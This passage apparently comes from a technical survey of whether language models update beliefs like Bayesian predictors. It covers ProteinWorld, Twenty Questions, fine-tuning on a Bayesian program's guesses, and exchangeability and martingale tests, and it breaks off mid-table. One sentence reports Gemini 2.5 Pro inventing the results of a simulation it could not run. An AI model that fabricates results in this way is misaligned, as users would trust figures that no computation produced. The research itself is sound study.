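The full results followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the reference after a few experiments. The probability they gave the right protein was over 30 percentage points lower than that given by an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to zero KL divergence when they used it, however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end. They also re-checked correct answers for thousands of tokens.

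In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another through curves and products, and no simple formula gives the posterior. Filbry and colleagues estimated it by simulating 30,000 examples of each protein. They tested the older model Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version. A small example, again with four proteins, shows what went wrong when the model worked without code. The two distances in the table are calculated from the published probabilities.

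| Answer | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | TVD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 36.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 26.1% | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 10.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 84.7% | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.42 | 4.89 |
| Reasoning and code | 37.2% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 26.6% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini described the simulation it needed but could not run, and made up the results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from typical values and ruled out two proteins that had a combined probability of 42% under the reference posterior. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference. Code also brought the KL divergence close to zero across the 40 runs of the hard version.

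The two distances rank the bad answers differently. The answer with two zeros is closer to the reference by TVD, but more than four times as far away as the other by KL divergence, even after zeros are replaced with one in a million, following Filbry and colleagues' rule. They chose KL divergence with the reference first because it penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis that is still possible. This is a good choice for a sequence of experiments, since no later evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

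### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, with 40 animals as targets and up to 20 yes-or-no questions per game. No outside source gives the probability of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" for a hippopotamus, so they built the reference from the model's own likelihoods. The test therefore measures coherence, like the Dutch books of the previous section, rather than agreement with a correct posterior.

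The model keeps a list of animals and estimates how well each one fits all the answers so far. Rescaled to add up to 1, these estimates are its posterior. For the reference, the model estimates separately how probable each answer is for each animal, and the tester multiplies the estimates. Suppose the answers to "Does it swim?" and "Is it furry?" are both "yes", and only two animals are on the list:

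| Animal | Swims | Furry | Product | Reference posterior | Overall fit | Model's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea otter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Hippopotamus | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 19% | 0.6 | 40% |

The KL divergence is 0.10, because the model's overall judgement favours the otter less than its separate judgements require.

Without reasoning, the models were again far from the reference. Reasoning helped all three models that had it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But Filbry and colleagues also changed how they measured probabilities, taking them from the "Yes" and "No" tokens when reasoning was off and asking the models to state them as numbers when it was on. Reasoning may also make the likelihoods more definite. If a model gives every fitting animal 1 and every other animal 0, both calculations leave the same animals equally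 probable and the KL divergence is zero. ProteinWorld doesn't have these problems, so it is much better evidence that reasoning helps.

The games do show a practical benefit. BED-LLM, an earlier program, tracked beliefs outside the model and used the model only to estimate single likelihoods. With reasoning on, three recent models named the animal about as often when they handled the whole process themselves as when they used BED-LLM.

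### Training on a Bayesian program's guesses

Training can also bring a model closer to the reference. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) developed the flight recommendation task described in the previous section to test updating, then used it as training material. They defined 624 simulated users, each with a fixed set of preferences. Because there are so few, a program they call the Bayesian Assistant can calculate the exact probability of each user after every choice. It recommends the right one of three flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

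Untrained models did much worse. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and most of the others hardly improved after the first round. People who played the assistant for 48 of the users improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step, presenting the flights as plain numbers and extending the task to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve their results. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, and the Bayesian Assistant had the advantage of knowing the complete list of possible users.

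Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on either the users' actual choices or the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on actual choices | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
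| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Surprisingly, models learn better from educated guesses than from correct answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain. A related explanation is that the Assistant's guess always follows from the evidence, but the correct answer in an early round often doesn't, so a model can't learn to infer it.

The models trained on these guesses agreed with the Assistant about 80% of the time. Agreement on the best flight is weaker than agreement on the posterior, because many different beliefs about a user lead to the same recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the beliefs themselves, estimating Gemma's from its activations. After four rounds, the KL divergence from the Assistant's beliefs was 0.25 for the version of Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses and 0.40 for the version trained on actual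 choices.

When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the Assistant about the best flight, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The other version gave them 48% and 26%. The Bayesian-trained model also erred more often when the Assistant was nearly undecided. Its mistakes are thus mostly near misses, which a simple count of agreements does not distinguish from larger errors.

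Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked whether this model revises a belief round by round. They blocked some of the connections between tokens to restrict how the model could use the evidence. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, and to 68% when it could only combine all the evidence at the end. The model seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end than on keeping a running belief, although neither method alone explains its performance.

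Models trained only on flights also made better recommendations for hotels and in a web shop with real products. Van Steenkiste and Linzen take this as a sign that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference, but the results do not establish this. In all three tasks, the model predicts someone's next choice among a few options from their earlier choices, so a general skill at learning preferences would transfer equally well. The web shop also has no reference posterior, so better predictions there do not show that the updates are Bayesian. Transfer from flights to coins or medical symptoms would be more convincing.

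### Calculating a posterior and updating on ordinary text

These experiments test two different capabilities. In ProteinWorld, the prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, and a model has to recognise the right formula and apply it. Ordinary text leaves these probabilities out. For example, a driver may mention that her headlights are bright without saying that this happens with 5% of flat batteries and 90% of other faults. The model then has to notice that the remark is evidence, judge how strong it is and adjust its prediction, often without writing out any steps.

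A model can be good at calculating a posterior in written steps and bad at updating without them, or the reverse. Given the same numbers in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B calculated the ProteinWorld posterior correctly when it could write out the steps but got it wrong when it had to answer at once. The small models that Gupta and colleagues tested show the opposite pattern, largely ignoring a sentence that stated the coin's bias but adjusting to the flips themselves. A model that had only learned to apply formulas would find the stated bias easier to use than the flips.

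Reasoning may narrow the gap, because a model can estimate a prior and likelihoods for the driver's car and then apply Bayes' rule. The calculation will probably be right, but as the previous section showed, the result is only as accurate as the estimates. A near-perfect score in ProteinWorld is therefore good evidence that a model can analyse an experiment with known error rates, but poor evidence of how much its beliefs shift when a user's spelling suggests that they are a child.

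The implicit capability is harder to measure against a reference, because the tester has to know the process that generates the data, while the model sees only the data. One way is to give the model the same problem in three versions: with all the numbers and room to reason, with all the numbers but no room to reason before answering, and with only the data. For coins, the third version could begin with the results of several hundred earlier coins from the same machine, so that the model can learn how common each bias is. Without these results, a large distance from the reference could mean that the model updates badly or that it assumed different frequencies for the biases.

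## Order, self-generated data and whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A model can score badly against a reference posterior just because it started from a different prior, but some requirements of Bayesian updating hold for any prior. For example, a Bayesian predictor that assumes the order of its data is irrelevant must make the same forecast whatever the order. Researchers have used such requirements to test whether in-context learning is a form of Bayesian updating.

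### The implicit-inference hypothesis

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from its prompt by inferring a hidden "concept" behind the text. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues with "Polish". On their account, the model has seen many short biographies in training, in which a nationality follows a name. The examples make this kind of text the most probable, and the prediction follows from it:

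P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last factor is a posterior. The coin forecasts in earlier sections have the same form, with the coin's bias as the concept. If a typical example is half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten such examples reduce the wrong concept's odds by a factor of about 1,000.

Prompts of this kind differ from real biographies, which rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's answers still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the odd jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines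 which tokens are likely.

They then trained small transformers and recurrent networks on artificial text of this type. Both kinds of network learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning did not emerge when the training data lacked hidden concepts. But accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, and this dependence later became the main objection to the hypothesis.

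### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Data are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on the order in which they arrive. With the uniform prior from the previous section, the probability of three heads followed by a tail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. A tail followed by three heads has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent, as *Deep de Finetti* (2023) points out. The flips in this example are not independent, because a head on the first raises the probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

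The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a surprising converse. Any predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable behaves exactly as if it had a prior over some hidden parameter θ and regarded the data as independent once θ is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over θ, weighted by the prior, of P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

Language models have no explicit prior, but if a model's predictions are exchangeable, a tester can treat them as the forecasts of a Bayesian predictor without looking inside the model.

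The theorem requires a sequence that is infinite or can be extended without limit. Suppose a bag holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red then black is as probable as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But no hidden parameter makes them independent, because two independent draws would sometimes both be red. For labelled examples, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to cases where the inputs are independent draws and the input-label pairs are exchangeable. The hidden parameter is then the relation between inputs and labels.

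Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, draw on de Finetti's view that uncertainty about a hidden parameter is uncertainty about data not yet seen. Someone who knew the results of a coin's next million flips would know its bias almost exactly. A tester can therefore have a model generate many possible sequences of future flips and use the variation between them to measure its uncertainty about the coin's bias. Ye and Namkoong also suggest ways to make a model's predictions more exchangeable, such as changing its training data, penalising order dependence in training or restricting which tokens its attention heads can use.

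### The martingale property

Testers can't check every order, because 25 heads and 25 tails can be arranged in over 100 trillion ways. They often check the martingale property instead, which follows from exchangeability. It requires that a model's forecast not change on average when the model first generates some of the missing data itself.

After 3 heads and 1 tail, the exact forecast with a uniform prior is 2/3. Suppose the predictor now imagines a fifth flip, drawn from its own forecast, and predicts the one after it:

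| Predictor | Forecast after an imagined head (probability 2/3) | Forecast after an imagined tail (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 5/7 | 4/7 | 2/3 |
| Another model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The second model fails because its average has moved from 0.667 to 0.7 without new evidence. The 0.7 is also the probability this model gives to heads on the sixth flip after seeing only the four real flips, so it treats the fifth and sixth flips differently although nothing distinguishes them.

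Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give an example in which the martingale property would matter. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It uses a language model to generate results for the other 50 many times, then decides from the average result whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the martingale property, the generated results shift that average as if they were real evidence.

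The martingale property is necessary for exchangeability but does not guarantee it. Suppose a predictor starts at 0.5 and, after every flip, moves a fifth of the way towards 1 for heads or towards 0 for tails. From a forecast of p, it moves to 0.8p + 0.2 with probability p and to 0.8p otherwise. These average to p, so the predictor has the martingale property. Yet its forecast is 0.60 after three heads then a tail, and 0.69 after a tail then three heads, because it gives older flips less weight. The discounting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to small models' coin predictions also has the martingale property.

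### Tests on coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in fewer experiments, GPT-4. The data were coin flips, numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and invented patient records in which 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one had a disease. The prompts for coins and numbers stated that the data were independent draws from one distribution. The models then continued each sequence up to 200 times, and the researchers computed three statistics:

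- The first is the average of the values in the first half of the generated sequence minus the average in the second half. If heads make up 70% of the first half and 75% of the second, it is −0.05. It should be close to zero.
- The second compares how closely a generated value is related to the next value and to one further along. In exchangeable data, the distance should make no difference.
- The third is the spread of the coin's estimated bias across the generated sequences, which indicates how unsure the model is about the coin. It should halve when the number of real flips quadruples.

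They compared the first two statistics with the range in which 95% of results from an exact Bayesian program would fall.

| Data | Generated sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Half as long as the real data | Mostly within the range, except for the smaller GPT-3 and, for two of three biases, GPT-4 |
| Coins | Twice as long | More frequent violations |
| Coins | Ten times as long | Steady drift towards heads in Llama 2 and Mistral, the only models tested |
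| Numbers with a mean of −1 | Half as long | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients | Half as long | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 passed the test on the numbers, but the variance of the numbers it generated was too low, at 0.71. A Bayesian predictor that knew the true variance was 1 but was unsure of the mean would generate numbers with a variance above 1. On the third statistic, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the number of flips grew. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate.

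Falck and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is false. They also suspect that instruction fine-tuning worsens results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models with such training, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

The long sequences are the weakest part of this evidence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will have done so in 22% of sequences after 25 steps and in 63% after 100. Failure over a long sequence is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast. Falck and colleagues make the same point, which is why they kept most sequences short and discarded outliers. The violations on short sequences of numbers and patients are harder to explain this way.

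The tests also reject only Bayesian predictors that treat the data as exchangeable. A predictor whose prior allowed for coins that change over time could give the fifth and sixth flips different probabilities and still follow Bayes' rule. The prompts were meant to rule this out by stating that the flips are independent, but that statement may have little effect on a model's predictions, just as a stated bias had little effect on those of Gupta and colleagues' small models. Xie's theory does not assume exchangeable examples either, although Falck and colleagues argue that its other assumptions have almost the same effect. Their results rule out exact, order-independent inference in these older models, but leave open whether the models infer hidden concepts approximately.

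### The cost in log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They propose measuring how much worse a model predicts than a Bayesian one. If the data come from the process that the Bayesian predictor assumes, the expected difference is:

extra log loss = sum over positions of the expected KL(b, q)

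Here b is the Bayesian forecast at each position, which is treated as correct, and q is the model's forecast. Order dependence then counts only to the extent that it makes predictions worse.

If the order of the data carries no information, the extra loss has two parts:

average extra loss with one order = extra loss of the order-averaged forecast + cost of using one order

The tester gets the order-averaged forecast by presenting the same data in many orders and taking the mean of the model's forecasts. The log loss of this mean forecast is never higher than the average log loss of the separate forecasts. The extra log loss from using one order is therefore never negative on average, and it is zero for a model that gives the same forecast for every order.

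Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 2/3, and a model gives 0.6 when the flips come in one order and 0.8 when they come in another. The table gives losses in bits (log loss with base-2 logarithms). A forecast of 1/2 for a fair coin flip has a loss of 1 bit.

| Forecast | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (first order) | 0.014 |
| 0.8 (second order) | 0.070 |
| Average of the two losses | 0.042 |
| 0.7 (order-averaged forecast) | 0.004 |
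| Cost of using one order | 0.038 |

Nearly all of this model's extra loss relative to the Bayesian predictor comes from using only one order instead of averaging over orders.

Chlon and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

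Chlon and colleagues made each of these forecasts by mixing the model's own forecast with 1% of a uniform forecast, so that no outcome had a probability near zero. Mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the loss, but it can reduce it by much more when the model's own forecast was extreme and wrong.

After 256 flips, an exact Bayesian program loses only about 0.003 bits per flip because it doesn't know the coin's bias exactly. This is a stricter standard for judging the figures than the 1 bit needed to encode a fair flip. By this standard, the 7B model's adjusted forecasts are about as good as those of an exact program that has seen 30 flips, and the 14B model's are about as good as those of one that has seen 50. The models therefore fail to use much of the information in a long sequence, although this adds little to the loss on any one flip.

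A low extra loss after 256 flips also doesn't show that a model is Bayesian, since a predictor that just repeats the observed share of heads would do about as well. Chlon and colleagues therefore looked at shorter sequences. After four flips, the 7B model's order-averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed share, by 0.13 bits. But the observed share is a weak baseline, because it gives a probability of zero to any side that has not come up yet. Adding one to each count fixes this, and the model's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to this adjusted share by only 0.017 bits. The adjusted share is also the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior, so the comparison can't show whether the model is Bayesian.

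Most of the extra loss seems to come from order. When Chlon and colleagues averaged over orders, the divergence after 256 flips was only 0.0022 bits for the 7B model and 0.0010 bits for the 14B model. They took KL divergence in the opposite direction for these figures, so the difference between the two sets of figures is only a rough estimate of how much loss order adds.

Order added little to the log loss for coins, but its effect varies widely on more realistic tasks, so a tester can't assume it will be small. In a general-knowledge test with eight examples in the prompt, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.002 nats. In questions that came with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging lowered it by 0.104 nats per token, so the right answer typically got 11% more probability per token. The same averaging lowered Llama 3.1 8B's log loss by only 0.010 nats.

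### Exact structure against predictive cost

The two groups' results are compatible. Falck and colleagues tested whether predictions have the exact structure that Bayesian inference requires, while Chlon and colleagues measured how much worse predictions get when they depart from a Bayesian forecast. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a model that always gives heads a 50% chance makes forecasts that are exchangeable and have the martingale property, but it predicts biased coins badly.

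Chlon and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen2.5-7B, where a change that brought the model closer to the structure of a Bayesian predictor made its predictions worse. Order can affect a transformer's forecasts because the model receives information about each token's position. Small transformers trained without this information gave the same forecast for every order. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers reset the position information so that every example seemed to start at the same place. Forecasts then varied 21 times less between orders, but log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636.

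A low extra loss somewhat limits how much forecasts can depend on order. Chlon and colleagues proved that the average squared total variation distance between the forecasts for two random orders is at most twice the average extra loss in nats. However, an extra loss of 0.020 bits still allows typical differences of 17 percentage points. Differences of that size would matter little to someone who wants a single forecast with a good average score, but they would be serious for a doctor if a patient's estimated risk depended on the order of the test results.

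The drug company in the earlier example needs the martingale property as well as a low loss, because it feeds the model's output back into the prompt 50 times. Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts only on supplied data, so their results don't show whether a model drifts when it generates data itself. They also used newer models than Falck and colleagues, and nobody has yet shown that the violations in Llama 2 or GPT-4 raised the loss only slightly.

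Neither approach establishes that a model carries out Bayesian inference internally. Chlon and colleagues provided partial evidence by showing that the number of heads so far can be read almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from one sequence to another, the prediction changed accordingly. The model evidently uses the count, but a predictor that simply repeats the observed share of heads would also use it.

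### Drift over repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in one list. Before each new answer, they read the model's probability for every option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

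Their measure of drift compares a model's forecast for its next answer with its average forecast for an answer several steps later. If the first forecast is 60% for A and 40% for B, and the second is 45% and 55%, the distance between them is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. They average these distances over questions, starting points and numbers of steps. A model with the martingale property scores zero.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways to reduce drift. They asked the question separately a few times and put the answers, called "seeds", at the start of the list. They also fine-tuned the models to make their early forecasts match their later ones. Each method reduced drift, and using both generally worked best. The table shows Llama's results on a test of common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

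| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once, without a list | 78% | 0.107 |
| List without seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| List with five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Less drift did not reliably mean better calibration. Seeds made the list more stable but raised the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

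They also suggest that a model has a coherent "true" belief, which it reaches only after the early drift. The second row of the table makes this doubtful. The long list without seeds produced much worse answers than asking once, so a forecast can settle on wrong values.

The experiment is also weak evidence about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. The prompt told the models to draw every answer independently and ignore the earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same probabilities at every step, so it would pass the test without learning anything. Unlike new coin flips, a model's repeated answers to a question contain no new evidence about that question. The method is more useful for getting a stable forecast than for testing how a model learns.

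### Drift while reasoning

A model also generates its own data when it reasons in writing before it answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the change in a model's belief can be predicted from where the belief started. They fitted a line across many questions:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for ideal Bayesian updating. If M is 0.1, a belief of 90% rises by 8 points more, on average, than a belief of 10%. GPT-4o estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning and judging how strongly it supported a claim at each step.

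The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events and 0.103 for questions of opinion. He and colleagues conclude that models entrench their initial beliefs. Errors in GPT-4o's estimates probably don't explain the result, since random errors in the initial belief would push the slope below zero.

However, a model that starts out too cautious would also get a positive score. Suppose it gives 70% to claims that are true 90% of the time, and 30% to claims that are true 10% of the time. As reasoning improves its estimates, the high ones should rise and the low ones should fall, so M is positive even though the model is becoming more accurate.

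On forecasting questions, combinations with larger scores made less accurate predictions, which fits entrenchment better than excessive caution. The opinion questions had the highest scores, but they have no agreed answers, so the two explanations are much harder to tell apart there.

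## Tasks that lie outside the model's prior

As the opening section showed, Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. This links the three capabilities, because an exact Bayesian learner can never learn a task in context if the task is so new that the learner's prior gives it zero probability.

Suppose a learner assigns equal prior probability to a coin landing heads 20% of the time and 50% of the time, but the coin really lands heads 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of 50% over 20% by 2.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.625. After nine heads and a tail, the odds are about 2,400 to 1, and the learner forecasts a 50% chance of heads, as it still will after a million flips. The posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true coin, which is 0.37 nats for 50% and 1.15 for 20%. The learner's expected loss therefore stays 0.37 nats per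 flip above the minimum.

More data can overcome a tiny prior, but not a prior of zero. If the learner had given the true bias a probability of one in a million, about 36 coin flips would typically make it the leading hypothesis. A model that fails after ten examples may therefore have a low prior for the task and need more examples.

If a model learns a truly new task from its prompt, either its prior was wider than the tester assumed or it is not doing Bayesian updating from that prior.

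### Choosing a prior after the fact

One objection is that some prior will fit almost any behaviour. The opening section described a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 whenever the last flip was heads. A Bayesian who is certain that coins tend to repeat their last result could make exactly those forecasts. In general, any predictor's forecasts define a probability for every sequence, and a Bayesian who is certain of that distribution makes the same forecasts. Calling a model Bayesian therefore rules out no forecasts unless the prior is also specified.

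The tester must fix the hypotheses and the prior before the test, so that the model can fail it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences and compared them with a Bayesian predictor that knew how the training sequences were generated. One transformer was trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. On new 20% and 80% coins, the narrower prior should reduce total prediction loss over 256 flips by 2.290 bits relative to the broader prior. The transformer trained only on those coins had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other transformer's.

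Another of their tests used a process outside the prior. Each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of values, and in training the two values changed independently of each other. For the test, Feder and Urbanke randomly reassigned the tokens to pairs, which destroyed the independence. A program that counted which token follows which would eventually learn the new pattern. The Bayesian predictor can't, because its prior includes only processes in which the two values change independently, so its extra loss should level off at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer.

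This is strong evidence, because a more flexible learner would not have kept making the same mistake. However, Feder and Urbanke point out that agreement in loss doesn't show that the network computes a posterior.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

Even when the training data are known, more than one prior can be reasonable. Suppose a machine makes coins of every bias, but a model trains on flips of only two of them, which land heads 20% and 50% of the time. A memorising predictor assumes that any new coin is one of those two, while a generalising predictor has a uniform prior over every bias the machine can produce. After nine heads in ten flips of a new coin, the memorising predictor predicts heads with probability 50%, and the generalising one with probability 10/12, or 83%.

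Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns, to fit straight-line relationships (linear regression) and to classify items. They describe a trained model as a mixture of the two predictors:

prediction = w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction

With w = 0.25, the forecast for the new coin is 75%. The weight depends on training:

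log(w / (1 − w)) = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for that predictor's extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted α, γ and one constant inside ΔK.

The formula accounts for two known effects:

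- **Task-diversity threshold.** Models trained on a few tasks memorise them, while models trained on many tasks behave like the generalising predictor. A long list of tasks is complex to store and lowers the loss only slightly.
- **Transient generalisation.** With an intermediate number of tasks, a model first generalises and later memorises, because the benefit of a lower loss builds up with training while the penalty stays the same. Further training can therefore make a model worse at learning new tasks from its prompt.

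The mixture predicted the transformers' outputs with an R² of 0.97 for regression and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and it also predicted them well in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. But they fitted and tested it on sequences from the training tasks, so it is still unclear how well it describes behaviour on new tasks, where the two predictors differ most.

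Researchers disagree about whether a generalising model is Bayesian, although both sides describe the same forecasts. Some say it isn't, because the memorising predictor is the best one for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian for the wider distribution from which those tasks came, and that the answer depends on the assumptions. The wider prior was at least not invented after the fact, since the experimenters drew the training tasks from it. The weight w is more open to the objection that it was invented after the fact, because its constants come from the models' own behaviour.

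Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tried to recover a small transformer's prior directly from the model, using the method that Ye and Namkoong suggested for measuring uncertainty. The model generates sequences from an empty prompt, and the share of heads in each sequence counts as a draw from its prior. For a model trained on coins of every bias, the draws closely matched a uniform prior. When the prompt contained 5 heads and 27 tails, they closely matched the exact posterior. The same method reproduced the task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation.

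Comparing forecasts alone can miss such differences in belief. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and someone who thinks its chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80% both give the first flip a 50% chance of heads. But the method for recovering the prior relies on the model's generated data being exchangeable, at least in the long run, so Llama 2's drift towards heads, described in the previous section, would distort the result. On unfamiliar regression prompts, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the method was responsible.

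### Forecasts that no single hypothesis makes

A Bayesian learner can seem to go beyond its prior by averaging the predictions of its hypotheses. Suppose its prior allows only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time. If it assigns these hypotheses probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, it forecasts a 50% chance of heads. That is the correct forecast for a fair coin, even though the prior excludes fair coins.

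*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) uses these two hypotheses to show that a learner can get worse with more data. If the learner starts with equal credence in each, its first forecast is 45%. As flips of a fair coin accumulate, the posterior settles on 60%, the hypothesis closer to the truth in KL divergence, and the expected extra loss rises from 0.005 to 0.020 nats.

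Müller and colleagues also trained small transformers on curves. A model that had seen only step functions predicted a smooth slope, because it averaged over many possible steps. A model trained on straight lines and level sine waves could continue a slightly sloped wave. The exact posterior predicted both results, as well as a failure to fit bumps. The average of a step up and a step down can describe a bump, but each step fits part of the data so badly that the posterior gives it almost no weight, and more data doesn't help.

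These results seem to contradict *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), in which Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni also trained transformers on a mixture of lines and sine waves. The models chose well between the two, but their predictions became erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a sine wave and both contributed substantially. Models trained on waves also failed at extreme frequencies, which appeared in only about 100 of a billion training examples.

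The two findings are easier to reconcile than Müller and colleagues suggest. Their waves sloped only slightly, and Yadlowsky and colleagues also got reasonable predictions when either the line or the wave dominated the sum. Both sets of experiments therefore show generalisation close to the training mixture, and neither shows that a transformer can learn an arbitrary new function.

With more data points, the exact posterior for the sloped wave also settled on a wrong answer, but the transformer still predicted a sloped wave. Müller and colleagues call this departure from the posterior an approximation error, although it improved the prediction. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that transformers are less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single hypothesis. Panwar,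 Ahuja and Goyal (2024) report in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* that transformers can generalise to unseen function classes by deviating from the Bayesian predictor.

Training does little to prevent such deviations. A research note, *A Research Question*, describes a hypothetical model that is trained on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 and then tested on a fair one. Only about 2 in 10,000 training sequences of 100 flips contain exactly 50 heads, and almost no training sequence of 1,000 flips contains exactly 500. The model's predictions on long, evenly balanced sequences therefore hardly affect its training loss.

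### Prompts with zero probability

In these examples the prior excludes the process that generated the data, but the data are still possible under the prior. A coin with a 50% chance of heads can land heads in nine of ten flips. If the prompt has zero probability under the prior, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero and the posterior is undefined.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, studied this case with artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" already breaks the rule about order, so it can't occur in training. A model can still follow the other rule by adding one "a". Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

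The table shows how often transformers, the LSTM (a recurrent network) and Mamba (a state-space model) followed the remaining rule. "Guessing" means choosing every token at random.

| Broken rule | Remaining rule | Guessing | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
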